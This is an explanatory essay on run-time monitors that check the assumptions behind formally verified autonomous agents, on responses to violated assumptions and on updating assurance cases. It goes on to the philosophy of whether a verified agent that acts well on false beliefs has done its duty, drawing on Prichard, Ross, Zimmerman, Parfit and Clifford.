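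## What can be checked while the system runs?

Engineers can recheck some of a proof's assumptions on every journey. For example, Yang and Ozay assume that at most *k* measurements go missing in every window of *m*, and a small program can count the missing measurements as the car drives. Such a program, called a run-time monitor, checks the deployed system and reports when an assumption no longer holds.

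Monitors are especially important with structured abstractions. If a combination of percepts that the engineer left out occurs on the road, the agent is in a situation the checker never explored.

### One description for the checker and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, generate the verification environment and the monitor from the same description of the world, so the monitor checks the assumptions used in the proof. This description is a trace expression, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. An event is a percept appearing or disappearing, or an action by the agent.

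One of their assumptions about the cruise control is that the driver accelerates only when the distance is safe. In simplified notation, it becomes three linked expressions:

```
W1 = (+safe : W2)  or  (-safe : W1)  or  (-acc : W1)
W2 = (+acc : W3)   or  (-safe : W1)  or  (+safe : W2)  or  (-acc : W2)
W3 = (-acc : W2)   or  (+acc : W3)   or  (+safe : W3)
```

Here `+safe` means that the percept "safe" appears, `-safe` means that it disappears, and `acc` is the percept that the driver is accelerating. The colon means "and then", so `+safe : W2` allows "safe" to appear if the rest of the sequence fits W2. W1 applies while "safe" is absent, W2 while "safe" is present and the driver is not accelerating, and W3 while "safe" is present and the driver is accelerating.

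The monitor tracks the current expression. For each event, it looks for a matching branch and moves to the expression after the colon. If no branch matches, it reports an error. For example, if "safe" appears, the driver presses the accelerator, and then "safe" disappears, the monitor moves from W1 to W2 to W3 and reports an error because W3 has no branch for `-safe`.

That sequence is common on a motorway. If another car cuts in while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, "safe" becomes false before anyone could lift their foot. Careful drivers would regularly break the assumption, though it sounds reasonable.

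Trace expressions can also describe patterns that involve counting. For example, a rover may have to unload exactly as many soil samples as it has collected, however many that is. Linear temporal logic, which AJPF's property language extends, cannot express this.

A translator produces the verification environment by turning the trace expression into Java code. The code lists the permitted sets of percepts (ten of 16 under the two assumptions about the driver) and picks one at random each time the agent acts. AJPF then explores every possible pick.

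The monitor and the environment match only if this translation is correct. The 2018 paper's rule for listing the sets requires exactly one of two mutually exclusive events to be present. Read literally, the rule leaves four sets instead of ten, so the search never includes a driver with both feet off the pedals, although the monitor would accept one. This may only be an error in the printed formula. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, give a weaker rule that permits such a driver, but they still list a proof that the generated environments match their trace expressions as future work.

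### The cruise control in simulation

The experiment checked the cruise control's braking property, that the car always eventually believes it is safe again or braking. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a short first account of the experiment, gave different figures from the full paper. The 2021 study ran the check again with partly different assumptions.

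| Version | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Short paper, 2018 | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| Full paper, 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Journal version, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

The number of states varies a lot between versions, but in each one the assumptions cut it to between a third and two-fifths of what it was without them. In the full 2018 paper, a trace expression without assumptions produced the same 4,906 states as an environment written by hand, which is some evidence that the translator works.

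Ferrando and colleagues then ran the weakened program, which lets the driver override the agent and passes verification in AJPF only on the assumption that drivers never accelerate unsafely. In a motorway simulation, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, with the event and the expression that did not permit it. It only logged the error, so the crash could still happen.

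The 2021 study replaced the assumption about pressing both pedals with the assumption that the car believes the driver is accelerating before it believes it has reached the speed limit. The idea was that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. But the percept refers to the driver's pedal, and a cruise control is meant to reach the limit without it. The search therefore left out the most ordinary journey, in which the driver touches nothing. A monitor that checked this assumption would raise an alarm on the first such drive, and the engineers would then know to correct the assumption and run AJPF again.

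As long as the monitor reports no violation, the events so far fit the assumptions, so what AJPF proved under them applies to the journey up to that point. The monitor was also fast in the 2021 study, taking about half a millisecond per event, during which a car at 20 m/s travels one centimetre. The time per event did not grow as the journey got longer.

### Assumptions about what actions achieve

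Writing trace expressions by hand is difficult, so the 2021 study added a small language in which engineers write assumptions as near-English sentences. Each sentence requires that one belief hold only when another does, that one event come before another, or that an action cause a belief. A translator turns these sentences into trace expressions.

Ferrando and colleagues tried this language on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrols four waypoints and opens and closes its camera mast and its arm. Without assumptions, AJPF ran out of memory. With nine assumptions, including that the command to open the mast causes the belief that the mast is open, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. The researchers then made the mast fail in the simulation. The monitor reported the violation only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels, because until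 then the missing belief could still have arrived.

A monitor has the same difficulty with every assumption that something will *eventually* happen. The satellite's proof assumed that every request for a route eventually succeeds, and no finite log can disprove this, because a missing route might still arrive. Engineers can instead monitor a stronger condition, such as that every route arrives within ten minutes. If every route meets the deadline, the proof's assumption holds too. A missed deadline means that something is probably wrong, although the assumption may still be true.

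### A false belief that looks normal

These monitors receive percepts and actions but do not observe the road, so they can detect a sequence of percepts that the engineer ruled out but not whether a permitted percept is true. The table shows what happens if the monitor uses the assumption that no driver presses both pedals at once.

| Situation | Agent's beliefs | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes and the pedal sensors work | true | no alarm |
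| The driver really presses both pedals | true | alarm |
| The driver brakes, but a broken sensor also reports the accelerator | false | alarm |
| The radar reports a safe distance with a lorry just ahead | false | no alarm |

The last row is the dangerous case. "Safe" is an ordinary percept that appears on every journey, so the trace expression has to permit it. Removing all the assumptions would not help, because a monitor generated from an unstructured abstraction permits every combination and never raises an alarm. These monitors make it safer to use a structured abstraction instead of an unstructured one, but they do not establish that "safe" is true, which is a premise of the collision argument.

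Some sensor faults show in the data. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If it drops to ten, the agent can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. They say it is often harder to detect a sensor that has lost its calibration and sends wrong data at the right rate. The agent might still notice if it has a description of what the data should look like, such as a rule that a measured gap cannot jump from 20 m to 60 m in a tenth of a second. A radar that always reads 20 m too long would not break that rule.

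To catch such an error, the system needs another source of information about the same fact. For example, a monitor can compare a camera's estimate of a 20 m gap with a radar reading of 40 m. The mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. In the San Francisco accident, the taxi's software detected a disagreement between its wheel speeds and attributed this to a failed sensor, when the real cause was that one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg.

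Comparison also fails when both sources make the same mistake, for instance when glare blinds both. False reports can trigger too many alarms. Two detectors that each report an obstacle in 5% of empty scenes, independently, will disagree in almost one empty scene in ten. At ten decisions a second, that is about one alarm every second. Engineers would have to wait for a disagreement to last before acting on it, and Uber's one-second delay shows that waiting can be dangerous.

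### After an alarm

Dennis names three possible responses to a violated assumption: log it for later analysis, hand control to a person, or switch to a fail-safe mode. She leaves the choice open. During testing the choice is easy, because engineers can correct the assumption and check the program again, but on a moving vehicle each response can cause harm.

The system can reasonably log an alarm and carry on if the violation is harmless. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a driver who presses both pedals may be in no danger, but they leave telling harmless violations from serious ones to later work. AJPF can solve part of this problem before deployment. The original cruise control satisfies its property with no assumptions about the driver, so an alarm about the driver does not affect that guarantee, whereas the weakened program loses its guarantee as soon as the driver accelerates unsafely.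 Engineers could drop each assumption in turn, run the check again and record which properties still hold. The extra runs would use up some of the checking time that the assumptions saved, and they would not show whether a violation threatens properties that were not checked.

Handing control to a person assumes that the person is ready and better informed than the system. The operator in Tempe was looking away from the road. Cruise's remote staff connected after the taxi had started moving again, and the remote assistant in Austin wrongly said that the school bus was not showing its signals. A person who sees only the images from a faulty camera also lacks independent information.

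Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Slowing down or stopping can have drawbacks even for a slow robot. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It slows down if the dose rate passes one threshold, and halts and waits for retrieval if the rate passes a higher one. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands, in case they are unsafe. The paper gives lower exposure as one reason for slowing down, but at a constant dose rate a robot that crosses the same stretch at half the speed receives twice the dose. A robot that halts at the higher threshold stays where the radiation is strong, and anyone who retrieves it by hand has to go there.

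The system can also disregard the suspect sensor and rely on others. Fisher, Collins and colleagues list this option along with informing the operator and adjusting the mission. If the monitor has identified the wrong sensor as faulty, the system disregards the one that was correct. The result also depends on how the programmer wrote the plans. Suppose the cruise control stops accepting percepts from its radar. The program that accelerates only if it believes "safe" then brakes, while the version that accelerates unless it believes "too close" speeds up.

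The proof of any fail-safe must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. A program with one or two plans, like the agent that stops the Safe-ROS robot, is small enough to check against every combination of percepts.

### Actions that fail or take too long

Some alarms concern the agent's own actions. In many BDI languages, the agent either waits until an action finishes or has to track its progress with extra code. Dennis and Fisher observe in *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages* that an action that takes time can fail by ending without success or by still running when the agent needs to abort it. For example, a rover's wheels may report an error, or they may keep turning while the rover gets no closer to its destination.

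Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose that the agent keep a description of each action that states what must be true beforehand, what should be true afterwards, and how much time or energy the action may use. If the rover has not reached its waypoint within the limit, the agent marks the attempt as failed. It tries again after an isolated failure, but repeated failures change the action's status from "functional" to "suspect" and then to "deprecated". A planner then looks for a substitute, such as another route, and inserts it into the agent's plans. If the rover still arrives but now needs longer, the agent can update the time limit.

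The outline algorithm in that proposal compares the expected results with the actual ones while the action is still running and reports a failure at the first difference. Taken literally, it would mark every journey as failed at the first step, because the rover has not yet reached its waypoint. The time and energy limits are a better test. Later work built parts of the idea into Gwendolen. In *Implementing Durative Actions with Failure Detection in Gwendolen*, the agent continues to reason while an action runs, so it can respond to other important events and detect when the action fails. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, agents keep explicit descriptions of their actions and adapt when the actions stop performing as expected.

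Detecting failure in this way would help the search robot whose wheels jam. Its program records each arrival before the robot moves, and a check after the move could correct the false belief that it has arrived. But the check depends on a percept, and Stringer and colleagues assume that all reports to the system are correct. If the robot measured its progress by counting wheel turns, wheels spinning on loose rubble would produce a false report of arrival, and the agent would not detect the failure. A camera that recognises landmarks could reveal the error.

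Changing plans during operation also changes the program that AJPF checked, so Stringer and colleagues propose checking the patched plans again before the agent uses them. They hope to identify cases that don't need a full check, such as when a substitute action achieves the same results as the failed one. The Curiosity check took 51 seconds on a laptop processor, but one of the satellite checks took more than an hour, and a robot may have to wait somewhere safe for the result. Stringer and colleagues warn that a system that learns new actions may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous. For a drone, for example, they consider a controlled stop safer than an attempt to recover.

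### Keeping the safety argument current

Regulators and operators usually rely on an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It describes the system as it was when engineers wrote the argument, but sensors wear out, software changes and robots move to new sites. Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that a system should check for itself whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. The system would not recertify itself, but it would detect when it was about to leave those bounds and act to prevent the problem from getting worse.

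Abeywickrama and colleagues connect such checks to the assurance case itself. In their design, each claim can have a machine-readable label that identifies its monitor. Some monitors check an assumption about sensors or control, as the trace expressions do, and others track a confidence score for the claim. If the assumption fails, or the score drops below a set threshold such as 0.95, the claim reopens and engineers must review it. After a software update or a persistent alarm, the engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then decide which evidence to renew first, based on how critical each claim is and how much the new evidence will cost.

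So far, only the part used before deployment exists. A plug-in turns results from the probabilistic checker PRISM into an argument diagram and regenerates the diagram when the properties or results change. Engineers still link results from the other checker by hand. The monitors that would reopen claims during operation and the process for handling updates have been designed but not implemented.

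Waymo's school-bus fault shows why an update needs this kind of review. The rule about making way for priority vehicles had not changed, but a new release predicted other road users' intentions differently, and the cars began to drive past stopped buses. A review of only the changed component would have examined the predictions without reopening the claim about the rules. To reopen that claim, reviewers would have needed a recorded link in the assurance case from the claim to its assumption about how often a stationary bus appears to be blocked. Without that link, the claim would probably have stayed closed until someone outside the car reported the first incident.

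## Is it enough, ethically, to choose well on false beliefs?

A car may hit a pedestrian because its camera missed her, or because its agent believed she was there and drove on. The harm is the same, but Fisher and colleagues argue that the two cases differ and that verification can distinguish them. Once a model checker has shown that an agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous, any danger it causes must come from beliefs that were not accurate enough. They call such an agent "innocent".

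They compare this with how we judge people. We say that someone behaved safely if they took into account all the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could think of, even if things then went wrong. Similarly, aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely looks further. AJPF can examine an agent's choices in every execution, while nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions, so on this point a regulator could have better evidence about the machine than about the person.

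The case for judging an agent's choices by its beliefs is even stronger when we consider better sensors. An agent that brakes whenever it believes a pedestrian is ahead will hit fewer people with a better camera, while one that sometimes drives on despite that belief will still do so with a perfect camera. No program can respond to facts that never reach it, so it seems unreasonable to ask more of it than a good choice given its beliefs.

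However, the comparison with people applies only if the person has taken all the available information into account, a condition the proof leaves out. A driver who looks straight at a cyclist and mistakes her for a shadow is not excused by the fact that he would have braked for a cyclist. Philosophers have argued for about a century over whether what we ought to do depends on the facts, our evidence or our beliefs, and the value of a belief-relative proof depends partly on the answer.

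### Prichard's side road

H. A. Prichard argued in a 1932 lecture, *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, that a person's duty depends on their beliefs. W. D. Ross (1939) reproduces the argument in *The General Nature of What Is Right* and credits it with changing his mind. He had previously thought that duty depends on the facts. On that view, someone who has promised to return a book does their duty if the book arrives, even if they posted it carelessly and it got there by luck.

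Prichard's example is a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. If duty depends on the facts, the driver ought to slow down only if there is traffic. A driver who slows down and finds the road empty would have to conclude that there had been no duty to slow down. Hardly anybody thinks this. We think the driver owes other people that precaution whether or not a car is coming. The factual view also implies that nobody can ever be sure of having a particular duty, because nobody can be sure what an action will achieve.

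Defenders of the factual view can point out that we often try to change people's minds about their duty by correcting their factual beliefs. If a friend plans to vote for the wrong candidate, we argue about what the candidates will do. Prichard replies that if the argument fails, we still think the friend's duty depends on what the friend believes. On his view, we were trying to change the friend's beliefs so that a better vote would be their duty. Engineers do much the same for a car's agent when they improve its radar, because more accurate beliefs can make a better action its duty.

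Prichard went further and concluded that we are never obliged to bring something about, only to "set ourselves" to do so. A man who tries to move his hand may have become paralysed since he last moved it, so he can be sure only of trying. What AJPF can prove is similar, since it can prove that a car's agent sends the brake command, whether or not the car then slides on ice. By Prichard's standard, a driver who pressed the pedal has also done everything duty required.

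Ross extended the argument to mistakes about morality. Someone may be right about the facts but wrong about what those facts morally require, and Ross thought such a person ought to do what they believe is right. The verified aircraft can make a similar mistake, since its planner may class a power cut at a hospital as mere damage to property, or its ranking of harms may be wrong. But Ross adds that nobody should be content to have acted well only by the standard of a mistaken opinion. They should be rather ashamed, and should see that it would have been better to correct the opinion. The aircraft's agent does not revise its own ranking, so any correction has to come from the people who wrote it.

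In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman argues that Ross gives poor reasons for thinking duty depends on the agent's beliefs. Ross holds that a careless act can't be a duty, even if it turns out well, because it isn't reasonable. Zimmerman answers that, at most, this counts against the view that duty depends on the facts, and doesn't show that it depends on beliefs. Ross also says that we can always know whether we are doing our duty, which we couldn't if duty depended on the facts. Zimmerman replies that this is highly controversial, and that nobody could accept it without already having a view of what duty depends on.

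Ross argues that people who do what they think best are not to blame, and so have done their duty. Zimmerman's other reply is that this ignores excuses. Most moral philosophers agree that someone can do wrong without being to blame. A proof that the agent is "innocent" would therefore show that it is not to blame, but not that it did what it ought to have done.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Zimmerman thinks duty depends on the evidence. In one of his cases, a doctor, Jill, can choose from three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One drug would in fact be best, Jill believes another would be, and the evidence available to her favours the third. Zimmerman argues that it doesn't help Jill to be told that each drug is the right one in a different sense of "ought", because she can give only one and wants to know which.

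Derek Parfit took the opposite view in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that we need several senses of "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we believed what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe and those beliefs were true.

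In the article's example, someone takes a sweet from a baby for fun and throws it away, not knowing that it is poisoned. This saves the baby's life, but it is wrong relative to the thief's beliefs. According to the article, it would be preferable to use a single sense of "wrong" and ask "wrong given what?", but this approach breaks down. For example, a promise made under duress may not be binding, so nobody can say what a person ought to do given *only* that she promised. By its own account, the article does not reach a satisfactory solution.

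Engineers can use the three standards without settling how many senses the word has. Suppose a driverless car comes to Prichard's junction, and AJPF has verified □(A enter_fast ⇒ B clear), which means the agent enters the main road without slowing down only if it believes the road is clear. In every row of the table, the car enters without slowing down.

| On the main road | What the sensors recorded | Agent's belief | Judged by the facts | Judged by the evidence | Judged by the beliefs |
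|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A hedge hiding half the road | clear | right | wrong | right |
| A lorry | A lorry in plain view, which the software labels a shadow | clear | wrong | wrong | right |
| A lorry | An empty road, because of a fault nobody could have foreseen | clear | wrong | right | right |
| Nothing | An empty road, but the agent has kept an old belief about a lorry | not clear | right | right | wrong |

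The verified property rules out the last row and allows the other three. Of those three, the unforeseeable fault is the only one in which a careful driver with the same information would have done the same, so the comparison with competent people excuses only that case. To reach the evidence-relative standard, an engineer would also need the premise that the agent believes what the sensor record best supports. AJPF cannot check this because its verification environment generates percepts at random, so there is no evidence behind them during the proof.

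Much then depends on what counts as the agent's evidence. If the evidence is only the percepts that reach the program, the beliefs will nearly always fit it, because the program stores each percept as a belief. A manufacturer could then move all the difficult interpretation into the perception software and prove that the rest is blameless. We judge a human driver as a whole, so a fair comparison has to count everything the vehicle recorded as evidence. By that standard, the car in Tempe did badly long before its emergency rule applied, because its software kept discarding the record of where the woman had been.

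### Three drugs

The best-known case in this debate tests beliefs, evidence and facts together, and it is particularly awkward for a program with yes-or-no beliefs. It comes from Jackson (1991), who argued in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* that living ethically means doing what is likely to turn out well. He used this to explain why people may favour family and friends, since they can better predict what will help them. Mason, like many other philosophers, takes up his example in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill again has three drugs for her patient. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

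Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and the patient's death is worth −1,000.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Jill should give A. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, B's expected value is 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which exceeds A's value of 8 only when *p* is above about 99.8%. Yet Jill knows that A is not the best drug.

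This is a bigger problem than ordinary caution for the view that duty depends on the facts. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, explains that a doctor who withholds a drug because she isn't sure it is safe doesn't believe she is doing wrong, but doesn't know what she ought to do. Jill, on the factual view, can be certain that giving A is wrong, and she gives it anyway because she is conscientious. Zimmerman concludes that the view must be false, since conscientious people do not deliberately do what they believe to be wrong. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* rejects that premise, arguing that when the doubt in a case of this shape is about morality itself, a conscientious person can rationally choose an option that is guaranteed to be wrong.

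The case also defeats the simplest versions of the rival views. Jill doesn't believe that A is the best drug, so that belief can't be the reason she is obliged to give it. A isn't "probably the best" either, so Zimmerman's first rough wording of his own view also fails. A is right because it is the most reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which of the other drugs kills.

Fisher and colleagues' rule, that an agent never intends something it believes will lead to something bad, does not help here. Jill believes that one of B and C will kill the patient, but she does not believe that B will or that C will, so the rule allows her to give either.

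The result depends on how a program represents her doubt. Suppose it compares drugs by the worst harm listed for each, as the verified aircraft compares plans.

| What the program receives | What it holds about the drugs | Drug chosen | Chance that the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which drug kills | A leaves part of the complaint untreated; no harm listed for B or C | B or C | 50% |
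| The likelier answer, from a component that is 51% sure | B cures, C kills | B | 49% |
| "B may kill" and "C may kill" | Both may kill; A leaves part of the complaint untreated | A | 0% |

All three programs satisfy the property of never giving a drug they believe will kill, but only the one that receives the doubt as an explicit belief treats the patient sensibly. The middle row matters because many classifiers output only the most likely label, which turns a nearly even chance into a definite belief before the agent can take the doubt into account.

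Yes-or-no beliefs can therefore handle Jackson's case, provided that "may kill" is one of them. But a program with only "may kill" and "can't kill" is too cautious. Suppose that a fourth drug cures the complaint completely and kills one patient in a million. It is worth almost 10 on average, yet the program would still prefer A. An engineer could make the perception software report "may kill" only when the risk exceeds a threshold, and with these values the right threshold is about 0.2%. If A brought only half as much relief, it would be about 0.6%. The threshold depends on the other options and on how bad each outcome is, so whoever sets it is making an ethical choice outside the program that AJPF verified.

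Fisher and colleagues saw that they would need probabilities, and hoped to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is *more likely* than its other options to lead to a bad situation. If "bad" means that the patient dies, this property permits only A. If it means that the complaint is not completely cured, the property forbids A, because A is certain to turn out badly while B and C each have an even chance. So they say that the properties must also include measures of how serious each bad situation is.

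### Can a duty to look again be verified?

A false belief does not excuse someone who ought not to have held it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many voyages it has survived until he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, and says that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. The shipowner satisfies the property "he sends a ship to sea only if he believes that it is safe", so a model checker would find no violation.

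In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith uses the example of a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes because he has not read the journal article that warned against it. She calls his failure to read the article the "benighting" act, and the treatment an unwitting wrongful act. Ross had similarly thought that people who do what they mistakenly take to be their duty are to blame, if at all, for earlier acts that dulled their judgement.

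An engineer can verify some duties of this kind because looking is itself an action. For the aircraft that has to land in a field, the property could be

(A survey(field) ∨ B fuel_critical) R ¬A land(field).

The agent does not send the command to land in the field until it has sent the command to survey it or believes that its fuel is about to run out. The exception for fuel follows Ross, who says we should consider a question as fully as time allows and act when time is nearly up or more thought would not help. The engineer would need a copy of the formula for each possible site.

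The search robot's verified property about when it may leave works in a similar way, because it prevents the robot from giving up early.

Properties like these can hold even when the aircraft hasn't surveyed the field properly. The aircraft satisfies the formula as soon as it sends the command to survey, even if the resulting picture shows only fog. One survey also satisfies it permanently, although walkers may enter the field afterwards. AJPF can't express "within the last ten seconds", so the designer would have to add a timer that delivers the percept "survey out of date" and write a plan that responds to it. A duty to look again *when in doubt* also requires a percept for doubt. If the perception software reports only its most likely answer, the program gets no signal to look again.

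We need numbers to decide how much investigation is enough. Suppose Jill can run a test that correctly identifies whether B or C is the cure 99% of the time.

1. After one test that favours B, she can be 99% sure of it. B is then worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 on average, far less than A's 8, so she should still give A. The test has gained her nothing.
2. If she runs two independent tests and both favour B, the chance that B kills falls to about one in 10,000. B is now worth about 9.9, and she should give it.
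3. The tests disagree about 2% of the time, and she then gives A. Overall, two tests bring the average up to about 9.86, so they are worth running if together they cost less than about 1.86 in delay and discomfort.
4. If the second test always repeats the first one's mistakes, she is still only 99% sure after both, and should give A.

The verifiable rule "never give B or C without a test" would allow Jill to give B after a single test, and one patient in 100 would die. Requiring two tests is much better, but only if their errors are independent. Two tests made through the same dirty lens, for example, are not independent, and AJPF has no information about this. A model checker can therefore confirm that the agent tested before it acted, but whether it tested enough depends on error rates and the harm at stake, so the engineer has to justify the number of tests separately.

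### Who answers for a false belief?

With a machine, different parties usually commit the benighting act and the unwitting one. The agent lands in the field, but somebody else may have left it ignorant years earlier by choosing a cheap camera or leaving "survey out of date" off the list of percepts. Dennis and Fisher conclude that the developer or deployer is responsible for making sure that the system's reasoning is ethical. They use a classification of machines by the philosopher James Moor. A fitness tracker merely has an ethical impact, and some other systems make ethical decisions only because their designers built the right behaviour in. The verified aircraft reasons explicitly about right and wrong, but a full moral agent would decide its own criteria for them. Most experts think that no existing computer system does this to any meaningful extent.

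That settles who is responsible for the reasoning, but more parties could be responsible for a false belief. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, expect that liability will be complex and may fall on several parties, including manufacturers, operators and the environment. The environment can't compensate anyone, though, and someone chose to deploy the machine there. The cases from earlier sections show how much responsibility depends on where the false belief came from.

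| Why the belief was false | Case | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The program recorded a result before it happened | The search robot "arrives" while its wheels are jammed | The agent's programmers |
| The factory misaligned the sensor | Ford's radar modules | The manufacturer or its supplier |
| The perception design did not allow for the situation | People crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe | Uber, which designed the software and put it on the road |
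| The conditions differed from those in the tests | A detector tested mostly by day and used at night | Whoever chose to run it at night |
| A person gave a wrong answer | The school bus in Austin, January 2026 | The remote assistant, and the company whose car acted on that answer |

The agent's verified property could hold in every row, including the first, where the fault is in the verified program itself. So proving the agent "innocent" doesn't even show that its programmers are blameless.

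People can easily blame whoever was nearest the accident. In Tempe that was the operator, whose inattention the NTSB named as the probable cause. She was inattentive, but Uber had designed the car to rely on her during its one-second delay without alerting her when the delay began.

Written assumptions can help to place responsibility earlier. Suppose a supplier states that its detector misses far more obstacles at night than by day, and a company then runs its robots only at night. The company acted against evidence it had, so it is much more responsible than the supplier. If the supplier had reported only an average rate for day and night combined, the position would be nearly reversed. It would be sensible to state every environmental assumption in a proof, since nobody vouches for an unstated one, and to name the organisation that vouches for each.

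Charisi and colleagues suggest that the regulator, the manufacturer or the user could be responsible for deciding whether a system has been verified enough, so long as there is a clear account of what the checks covered. This seems too much to ask of users. A passenger can't judge whether a proof about the vehicle's beliefs, plus a measured miss rate, is adequate for driving on a wet night, and a pedestrian never gets the choice.

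Investigators also need records. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store the robot's internal states, including those of its ethical reasoning, in the moments before an accident. Lawyers would also need to understand how the robot reasons, which manufacturers may regard as a trade secret. For a verified agent, the box would have to store the raw sensor data too, because a log of beliefs and commands would only confirm that the agent chose correctly given its beliefs, which AJPF had already proved. To find out whether a belief was reasonable and, if not, who caused the error, an investigator would have to compare it with what the camera recorded.
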